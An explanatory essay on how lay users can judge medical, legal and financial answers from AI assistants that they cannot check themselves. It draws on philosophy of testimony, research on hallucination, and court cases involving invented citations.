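# Relying on medical, legal and financial AI assistants when the user cannot check the answer

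## Relying on an answer one cannot check

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a language model, that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most people who ask such assistants about their symptoms, court papers or savings are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the relevant field. A lay user who gets an answer about a drug or a filing deadline usually cannot tell whether it is right, and has to decide whether to rely on it anyway. Patients have always faced this decision with doctors, and clients with lawyers, so philosophers had studied it long before chatbots existed. Their conclusions about human experts apply only partly to AI assistants.

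### How many people ask

The following figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health. One in four of the company's more than 800 million regular users sent a health question each week, and more than 40 million people did so each day. By July, OpenAI was reporting that more than 300 million people asked health questions each week, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults* (2026). That is about 50% more than the January figures imply. Total weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by November, according to an interview with Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, cited in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

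Mint's *You can now connect bank accounts, track spending* reported OpenAI's claim that over 200 million users a month ask money questions. Many people also ask on someone else's behalf. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare during three weeks of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). None of these figures covers legal questions.

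Message counts are a poor measure of reliance. Between 1.6 and 1.9 million of the weekly health messages concern insurance, much of it bills and plan comparisons. Broader usage data are also hard to interpret as reliance. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that practical guidance was the largest category of consumer requests in OpenAI's data, at 28.1% in September 2026, but that category combines health and fitness with tutoring and how-to advice, and a language model sorts the requests.

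OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover well under half the day, so the figure is less striking than it looks. Over 580,000 health messages a week come from parts of the United States more than thirty minutes' drive from a general hospital. OpenAI says its tools should complement professional advice, not replace it, but someone asking late at night, far from a hospital, may have no professional to consult.

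### Three users, and what they stand to lose

The first of three invented users is alone at home in the evening when she gets a headache that reaches full force within a minute. She asks an AI assistant whether it can wait until morning. The cause could be a migraine or bleeding around the brain.

A tenant finds an eviction notice taped to his door. He asks whether it is valid and how many days he has to respond.

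A 58-year-old saver has a workplace pension that will pay her a fixed income for life. She is thinking of moving the money into an investment fund and asks whether she would be better off.

All three questions belong to high-stakes domains, meaning that losses are large and hard to reverse, and feedback comes late or is hard to interpret. People ordinarily use feedback to judge a source's reliability, which here means the share of its answers that are right for a given kind of question and user. A cook who uses an assistant for recipes discovers a bad one the same evening, and soon has a fair idea of how reliable the assistant is. The tenant may learn that his deadline was wrong only after he has missed it. The saver will wait twenty years, and even then she will not see what the other choice would have paid. The woman may get feedback by morning, but it can mislead her. If she waits and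 the pain fades, she may credit the assistant with good advice when waiting was risky and she was lucky.

Reported cases include both apparent help and alleged harm. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost some of her vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis and a stroke. Her mother then measured her blood pressure and went to hospital because of the reading. OpenAI chose this example and has an interest in presenting its product favourably. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Health is rolling out widely* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" delayed a user's care for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Neither case is evidence of how often such things happen. Unlike the woman with the headache, Santoso's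 mother could test part of the answer with a device at home.

### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He asks what could make such beliefs rational. Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition *p* and person B has none. Hardwig claims that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, then B has a good reason to believe *p*.

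B's reason is unusual because it is evidence that A has carried out the inquiry needed to find out about *p*. Hardwig denies that this evidence counts towards the truth of *p* itself, arguing that the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns of A's studies than it was before. In a chain of people who each cite the next, the last person must hold the evidence for *p*, or the whole chain supports nothing.

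One can dispute the first of these arguments. On a probabilistic view, anything that should raise B's confidence in *p* is evidence for *p*, and hearing *p* from a competent pharmacologist surely should. Hardwig anticipates this objection and replies that it makes little difference, since B's reasons depend on A's either way. That seems right, and this dependence is what matters for the three users. Epistemic dependence is believing something on the basis of a source's grounds, which one does not have and could not assess.

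Hardwig holds that a layman can rationally believe an expert even if the layman has not done the inquiry, could never do it, and cannot judge or even understand the expert's evidence. Any complex culture contains far more relevant evidence than one person could take in. If second-hand belief were irrational, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

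Hardwig then makes the stronger claim that refusing to defer is often irrational. He calls Kant's advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal, and says that anyone who always followed it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. In his view, a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not diagnose herself, even after reading up a little. She can raise objections, but she has to let the experts judge them, because only they can tell whether the objections are any good.

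Hardwig allows that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for a layman than for a fellow expert, who can test the arguments. When the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that Hardwig admits are not rational. When the layman cannot find out who the experts are, rational deference is impossible.

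Finding the expert is the hard part for someone using an AI assistant. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not their conclusions are right. A patient can look for signs of that inquiry in a cardiologist by asking other physicians, but then the patient depends on those physicians too. An assistant has examined no patients and argued no cases, though people who have done so wrote some of the text used to train it. The user's reasons for trusting an answer therefore have to trace back through the training to those people, and the user needs grounds for thinking that the answer still reflects their evidence. (Whether the answer counts as testimony, in the sense of someone telling another that something is so, is a question for theories of testimony.) Hardwig also says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's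 own. That would favour relying on the assistant if the user had nothing else to go on, but only if its answers are better than the user's own guesses, which the user cannot take for granted.

It is less clear whether someone who relies on an expert also *knows* what the expert tells them. Suppose an eminent physicist tells Hardwig that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig has checked the physicist's credentials but does not know what a quark is, so it sounds strange to say that he now knows this. Yet scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of an experiment on charmed particles, for which about fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. The report had 99 authors, and many of them could not have explained how a given number in it was obtained, so if knowledge requires having the evidence oneself, nobody knew the result.

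Hardwig leaves readers to choose between two conclusions. Either people can know something vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. Suppose the assistant gives the tenant the right deadline. On the community view, lawyers and court clerks jointly know it, and the tenant is not obviously one of them. Even if he does not know the deadline, he can still act sensibly if he has warranted reliance, which means adequate grounds for relying on the answer, whether or not it turns out to be true.

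### Reliance and trust

People who sit on a chair rely on it to hold them and are vulnerable if it doesn't, but many philosophers deny that this is trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) begins with things people care about but cannot guard at all times, such as a stamp collection, and so must leave with someone else. It distinguishes trust by what happens when it fails. Trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", whereas reliance on a chair can only be disappointed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues, with some justification, that later writers dropped "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal.

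A language model probably cannot betray anyone. The company that sells access to it might, and a user who feels betrayed by a bad answer may have the company in mind. The three users don't need to settle this. They need to know whether the answer is reliable enough to act on, though a patient and attentive reply in the first person makes it easy to slip from relying on the model to trusting it as one would a person.

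### Why a false answer reads like a true one

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to similar passages. In post-training, they refine it, partly by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer. To produce an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. This basic procedure does not include looking the answer up, though an assistant may also be able to search the web.

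Researchers call the plausible falsehoods that result hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to them even if the training text contained no errors. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count as valid whatever it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Tested on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, it will missort some fraction, and that fraction sets a floor under the errors it generates:

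err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as valid or invalid. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which the researchers expect to be small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will state false ones, and its error rate will be at least about twice err_iiv.

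Whether a language model can tell true statements from false ones depends on whether there is a pattern to learn, as there is in spelling but not in strangers' birthdays. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model is expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

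The same contrast explains why a wrong answer can be fluent. Grammar and the style of a solicitor's letter follow regular patterns, so a model reproduces them well whether or not the date in the letter is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Three popular models, asked for the title of his dissertation, each gave a plausible but incorrect one. The tenant's deadline in his local court and the exit terms of the saver's particular scheme are probably more like a birthday in this respect than like general medical knowledge about headaches.

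Post-training reduces such errors but leaves many in place, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who optimise for the score get models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

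It is unclear how much of this developers can fix. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. A model may therefore be bound to make some errors and still carry a usable signal of where they are, but that signal need not show up in the prose the lay user reads. The birthday and dissertation tests date from May 2025, and none of the models in the dissertation test searched the web. OpenAI says that its more recent GPT-5.5 Instant is better at explaining uncertainty and at recognising symptoms that need urgent care, according to IBTimes Australia. A user in late 2026 should probably expect fewer fluent errors than these examples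 suggest, but still some, since Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis also applies to reasoning and search-based models.

### The steps of the decision

The saver has months to decide and can take each step in turn. The woman with the headache has minutes, and should not spend them on a procedure when she could be calling for help. In order, the steps are:

1. Sort the claims in the answer by whether the user can check them, where checking means establishing whether a claim is true by means that do not rest on the source that made it.
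2. Decide what kind of source an AI assistant is.
3. Find out how assistants perform in tests, and whether those tests resemble the case at hand.
4. Judge the answer by the signs that a layperson can see.
5. Get a second opinion, from another AI or from a professional.
6. Decide how much weight to give the answer, and whether to act on it.
7. Consider whether the assistant or the professional has discounted the user's own account.
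8. Ask who profits from the advice and who answers for its errors.

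## Sorting the claims in an answer by whether the user can check them

The assistant's answer to the tenant with the eviction notice is a few paragraphs long and contains perhaps ten separate claims. He can check some of them in a minute and others not at all. His epistemic dependence on the assistant grows with the share of claims important to his decision that he has to accept without checking.

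He can find out how dependent he is by taking the answer apart:

1. Rewrite it as separate claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.
2. Ask what would settle each claim without the assistant. From easiest to hardest, the options are looking something up, reading a source carefully, asking a professional, and waiting for the outcome. Put the claim under the easiest option that would work.
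3. Mark the claims that would change the decision if they were false.
4. Ask what is missing. Rereading the answer won't help with this, because an omission leaves nothing in the text to sort.

An invented answer to the tenant might sort like this:

| What would settle it | Claims in the tenant's answer |
|---|---|
| Looking it up | The cited section of the housing code exists. The court named on the notice hears eviction cases. The court has a free form for tenants' responses. |
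| Careful reading | The section requires a notice to state the amount of unpaid rent. |
| A professional | The section covers his kind of tenancy. Taping a notice to the door counts as delivering it. He has five days to respond, starting the next day. The broken heating gives him a defence. |
| The outcome | The judge will probably allow him extra time to move. The landlord will probably settle once he responds. |

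The deadline matters most, and he needs a professional to check it. He might find "five days" on the court's website, but the day he starts counting from depends on whether taping the notice to the door counts as delivery. A housing lawyer could check everything in the first three rows without help, so the sorting depends on the reader. The predictions in the last row are hard even for the lawyer to check, because "probably" may have been right even if the judge refuses extra time.

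Legal claims suit this kind of sorting because they often come with a citation. It takes different kinds of checking to establish whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the point, and whether it applies to the user's situation.

### Does the case exist?

A user can usually check whether a cited case exists by looking it up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Citation Lookup, a free tool from the US non-profit Free Law Project. A user pastes in a citation, and the tool opens the case if it is in CourtListener, the organisation's archive. A related service for developers checks all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in the archive. A case missing from the archive might still exist, but a user who can't find it anywhere shouldn't rely on it.

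Invented cases became notorious in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief in New York full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was presented as a 2018 decision by a federal appeals court. Castel attached a copy to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two major commercial legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text of the fake opinion, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer using them to check a citation might have found an invented opinion.

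Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of similar cases since April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. He does not try to track every fake citation. Many entries record a warning but no penalty.

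Most of the American entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 885 such entries out of 1,492, or 59%, and 587 involving lawyers. In a separate database of 295 Australian cases, the share was 81%, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. Neither figure shows which group makes more mistakes, since nobody knows how many people in each group used AI without getting into trouble. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., told Law360 that the only invented citations he had seen came from lawyers.

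People without lawyers are still less able to catch invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. A free lookup tool solves the access problem, but people who don't know about the risk may not think to use it.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Some of the latest drop may be due to the time it takes to find and log decisions. The count is also a poor measure of subtler errors, which courts are less likely to notice.

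Looking up a claim counts as checking it only if the lookup does not rely on the assistant. Charlotin records a plaintiff in Indiana who got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index" in 2025, which contained further hallucinations. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a similar mistake by a Louisiana lawyer in 2026. The lawyer had written a draft with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

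### Does it support the point?

A case can be real and still not support the claim attached to it, and finding out requires reading the opinion carefully. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a commercial firm, analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Misrepresentations are probably undercounted, because a court can spot a missing case much more easily than a wrong summary of a real one.

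A lay user can search a court opinion for a quoted sentence, but will find it harder to tell whether the court decided the point or described one side's argument before rejecting it. If he can't tell, he should treat the claim as one he can't check and ask a professional.

Some companies have tried to reduce these errors with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves relevant documents from a legal database and a language model writes an answer from them. The best-known test of such tools is *Hallucination Free?* (2025) by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the test was preregistered (the researchers fixed their plan in advance), and the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a separate study in which general-purpose models hallucinated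 at least 58% of the time. Retrieval probably helps, but two studies of older systems are a weak basis for saying how much.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a newer test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not become consistently rarer. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is hard to reconcile with Charlotin's view that better models explain much of the fall in court cases. Perhaps the tools around the models have improved more than the models, or people have started checking. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1.

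In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist AI tool. According to Vaquill, the appeals court warned that using AI remains risky even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider.

### Does it apply here?

A Washington state judge named Wilson told Law360 about a document she believed a chatbot had produced. It cited and described the law accurately, but none of that law was relevant to the case. Someone who checked every citation against its source would have found no error. Wilson would rather get two or three pages from a litigant explaining who they are, what they want and why she should grant it. When a brief is full of law that doesn't apply, she sometimes can't tell what the person is asking for.

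Wendy Beetlestone, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, gave Law360 a worse example. When the other side asks her to dismiss a case, plaintiffs without lawyers often respond with AI-written arguments for dismissing it, because they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

Relevance also depends on whether a ruling is still in force. A higher court may have overturned it, but its text will look the same. Lawyers can look this up in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Hicks notes that commercial citators come with paid subscriptions, and that Free Law Project is still building a free one. The tenant probably doesn't have a citator, so he would need to ask a professional, as he would about whether the housing code covers his tenancy.

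### What the answer leaves out

Suppose all ten claims in the AI's answer to the tenant are true, but the answer omits a local rule that requires him to pay the disputed rent into court while the case is pending. He could check every claim, find no mistakes and still lose his home.

Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal trial court in New Jersey, told Law360 that AI-assisted filings often contain sophisticated arguments and too many claims but omit basic points, such as whether a statute of limitations, a legal time limit on suing, bars those claims. Hicks reports that when Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings, conceded points unnecessarily, or relied on rulings that courts had set aside. Hicks writes that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch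 a weak argument of this kind.

The tenant can find some omissions without a lawyer by comparing the answer with a list that someone else wrote. A court's response form or a legal aid office's guide for tenants might mention paying rent into court, and he would notice that the assistant's answer did not. He can also ask the assistant what it left out. The reply may be useful, but he has to check it too, and he still cannot know whether it is complete.

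### What outcomes can settle

The judge's ruling will settle some of the remaining claims, but it doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin told AFP lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinated citations because they were right on the merits. Someone with accurate advice may still lose a weak case. Results from many cases could be more informative, and researchers have begun to collect them.

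Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers had long accounted for about 11% of filings, but their share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, used about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

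To check for AI use, Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose each year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and has too few from people without lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented people who used AI.

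Cases brought without lawyers also produced more docket entries, which courts log for each motion, response and order. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries per court in the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above the pre-AI average. Part of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. These figures come from the 54 of 94 federal districts with full docket data.

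Outcomes changed little. Among cases that ended within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60% to 63%, and the share that settled rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (2026) also found no advantage in win rates.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy haven't shown that AI caused the rise. Filings were already increasing in 2021, household debt was growing, and federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf had pulled back by 2025. It adds that the benchmark cited for the detector did not include legal text. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't show how much AI text it misses. The economic explanation is harder to rule out. The share of cases without lawyers stayed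 flat until 2023, which counts somewhat against it, but Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and claim no causal effect.

Georgetown Law also takes the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as signs that people without lawyers may be doing better. Losses and dismissals together fell from about 79% to 76%, so any improvement is small. Stable outcomes also tell us little about the quality of AI advice. If easier drafting brought in people with weaker cases, better filings could have made up for the weakness, or the advice may have made no difference. The tenant can't learn much from these figures, because he is a defendant and state courts hear most eviction cases. Even a plaintiff in federal court would learn little from losing, since people without lawyers hardly ever win there, whether their advice was good or bad.

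### How much risk remains after checking

Suppose each of the tenant's ten claims has a 3% chance of being wrong, a figure invented for this example, and that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that all ten claims are right is then 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one error.

He can check the four claims in the first two rows of the table. If he checks them fully and corrects any mistakes, six claims remain, and the chance of at least one error among them is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. His work has removed roughly a third of the risk, and the deadline is still among the unchecked claims. Neither percentage includes the risk of an omission. (Whether the checks were worth his time depends on what an error would cost him.)

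The ten claims are probably not equally likely to be wrong. A user can easily check that a section of the housing code exists, partly because the code is on public record, and for the same reason the model may have seen that section many times in training. The local rule on taped notices is more obscure. Suppose the four easily checked claims each have a 0.75% chance of error and the other six each have a 4.5% chance. The average is still 3%, and the chance of at least one error is still 26%, but checking the four easy claims now lowers that chance only to 24%.

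Independence is an even less realistic assumption, because claims in an answer often share a premise. The tenant may have told the assistant that his landlord wants him out over unpaid rent, when the notice ends the tenancy for another reason. Or the assistant may have assumed the wrong state. In the extreme case, there is a 3% chance that the shared premise is false and all ten claims are wrong, and a 97% chance that all ten are right. Each claim still has a 3% chance of being wrong, but the chance of any error is now 3%, compared with 26% under independence, though any error now means the whole answer is wrong.

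If the errors in an answer are independent, finding one wrong claim gives the tenant no evidence about the others, but if they share a premise, it is a reason to distrust the whole answer. Claims that pass a check are reassuring only if the check could have exposed the false premise. If the assistant cited another state's housing code, for example, the tenant could look up the section and confirm that it requires what the answer claims, without noticing that it doesn't apply to him. He should first check that the answer is about his state, his kind of tenancy and the notice on his door.

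## Deciding what kind of source an AI assistant is

Users who cannot check a claim have to judge it by its source, and what they need to know about the source depends on what kind it is. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker to distinguish a mere source, such as a thermometer, from an informant, such as a witness. Someone who doubts a thermometer checks its calibration, while someone who doubts a witness asks how the witness knows and whether they have a reason to lie. The paper argues that people treat AI systems as informants in practice, though this doesn't show that they should.

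Suppose an AI assistant tells the woman with the sudden headache that she probably has a migraine and can wait until morning. This is bad advice whatever the cause, because a headache that peaks within a minute needs urgent medical assessment to rule out a bleed, but she doesn't know that. Philosophers disagree about whether she may believe the answer by default, and about who is at fault if she does.

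### What a hearer needs from a speaker

The main dispute about testimony is over what justifies a hearer in believing a speaker. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) illustrates the dispute with two cases. In the first, a friend who has always told you the truth says that the main road is closed. In the second, a new neighbour you have never met tells you the same thing, and you have no evidence for or against the neighbour's reliability. The road is closed in both cases.

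Reductionists hold that only the belief based on the friend's word is justified, because a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, from sources such as memory, perception and inference. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume, who held that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually fit the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary reductionist, thinks that a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent, and that presuming so is gullible. She recommends looking for the best explanation of why the speaker made the claim. A friend who reports a flying saucer may be joking, mistaken or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent to judge what she saw.

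Anti-reductionists also think the neighbour's word is enough, because they hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells them unless there is reason for doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they argue that people can learn so much from testimony only because they belong to a community of knowers, and object that reductionists expect each person to vet it alone. The objection has some force, because much of what anyone knows about which speakers are reliable came from other speakers, so a strict reductionist has little independent evidence to start from.

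A third position, the assurance view, is associated with the philosopher Richard Moran. It holds that telling someone something resembles making a promise. The speaker takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it that evidence alone would not. If a nurse tells the woman to go to hospital, the woman can hold the nurse responsible for that advice.

The usual objection is that promising to be right doesn't make anyone right. A stranger who overhears the nurse has received no promise but seems to have just as good a reason to believe her. One reply is that people who must answer for their mistakes tend to take more care. That is plausible, but it treats the assurance as evidence of reliability, which is what reductionists say a listener needs.

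### The case that AI answers are not testimony

Most accounts of testimony rule out machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust as one trusts a person.

The argument from intention is the weakest of these. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, even though she did not write them to inform the public. Jennifer Lackey, who uses this example, counts a communication as testimony if either the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or others reasonably take it to convey that information. Freiman notes that Lackey also holds that testimony comes only from persons, which excludes AI answers even if they seem to meet the second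 condition.

It is harder to see how a machine could be responsible for what it says. *AI assertion* argues that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents who deal with it can sanction it. A language model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Post-training may supply the descriptive function, but it is less clear what would count as a sanction. The woman can give the answer a bad rating or cancel her subscription, but the company, rather than the system, would feel the loss. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) blames the programmer or the user, not the computer, when a computer gives out false information.

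In a 2023 talk to Oxford's Metaphysics and Epistemology Group, Elizabeth Fricker called the output of ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa "fake testimony". She had earlier used the phrase for recorded announcements at railway stations, but accepted that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated still has the same basis for believing it. A source can therefore be good without being a testifier. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) similarly allows that language models may transmit knowledge, though differently from human speakers.

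Comparing an AI assistant to a station announcement is generous, because railway staff decide what the announcement will say. A language model has a looser connection to the people who wrote its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than who said what and which facts would defeat a claim. For headaches, the general pattern is that most are harmless, and a sudden onset defeats that reassurance. Medical texts often repeat the warning about sudden onset, so a model may well reproduce it, but rarer exceptions are probably more likely to be lost.

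*Grounding Without Corrective Control* also discusses the philosopher Quentin Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe. An answer can be a correct move in the game because a doctor might plausibly write it, and still be false about the world.

If the answer is not testimony, the woman has no default right to believe it on either of the main views, because reductionists grant no such right and anti-reductionists grant it only for testimony. DuVall similarly concludes that language models fail as ordinary testifiers on reductionist, anti-reductionist and hybrid views, though they can count as credible experts in limited circumstances. An anti-reductionist could extend the default right to cover AI systems, but the known tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods would then be a reason for doubt, and its strength would depend on how often they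 do so for questions like hers. Whether or not the right is extended, she would need evidence that the system is reliable.

On this view, the fault for a wrong answer lies with people, such as those who built and sold the assistant, or the woman herself if she ignored a clear warning. The view's main weakness is that it only describes what the answer isn't, so she still doesn't know what would entitle her to rely on it.

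### AI-testimony as a category of its own

Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and cannot bear responsibility, but thinks people need a concept for what they learn from them. He calls it AI-testimony, and sets three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or one can be inferred from it.
2. An AI generated the proposition and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
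3. The user experiences the output much as they would experience the same testimony from a human.

A defibrillator that tells a bystander to attach the pads fails the second condition because a person wrote the instruction in advance. A phone that reads out a message from the user's brother also fails it, because the message is the brother's testimony. The answer about the headache meets all three conditions. The third is a matter of degree, so an answer spoken in a calm human voice would meet it more fully than a typed one.

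None of the conditions concerns reliability. Freiman's full definition, which covers knowledge gained through AI-testimony, also requires the proposition to be true, but the woman can't use that as a test because she is trying to find out whether it is true. The third condition may work against her, since a human manner makes an answer easier to believe without making it more accurate. The fact that an answer is AI-testimony therefore doesn't entitle her to believe it by default.

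Freiman assigns responsibility for errors to the people and institutions behind the technology. This runs into what Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it may not be obvious whom to blame. The people who collected the training text, rated the answers and decided to sell the product may each have played some part in telling the woman to wait. Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them. (How institutions divide it in practice is a separate question.)

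Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that inventing concepts like this one does little to answer the important questions about AI sources. He proposes treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is a human testifier, in the way a scientist uses a model. He would work out what would justify relying on the human, then ask whether the AI is similar in the respects that matter.

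The woman might compare the assistant to a well-read stranger on the telephone who has never examined a patient, cannot examine her, and tends to agree with callers. Few people would stay at home on that stranger's word alone. The comparison is useful because people already know how to make such judgements, but she has to know which differences between the stranger and the assistant matter. A stranger who explained the causes of headaches fluently would probably know something about medicine, whereas a fluent explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence of medical knowledge.

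### AI answers as instrument readings

If the assistant is closer to a thermometer than to a witness, the woman should ask about its track record. Goldberg thinks instrument-based beliefs, which he defines as those formed through reliance on an instrument's output or "read-out", differ from testimonial ones. When a hearer relies on a speaker, the speaker's thinking is part of the process that produced the hearer's belief, so a fault in that thinking is also a fault in how the hearer formed the belief. He denies that the same is true when someone relies on a clock.

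*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews three accounts of what justifies trusting an instrument. Keith Lehrer thinks the user must have a trustworthy basis for evaluating the instrument's output and be able to answer possible objections. Ernest Sosa thinks people are justified by default in trusting their senses but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they build up by using it successfully. Alan Millar thinks people gain knowledge from an indicator through their ability to recognise what it indicates. For example, a driver can know from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full, because the fuel in the tank causes the reading.

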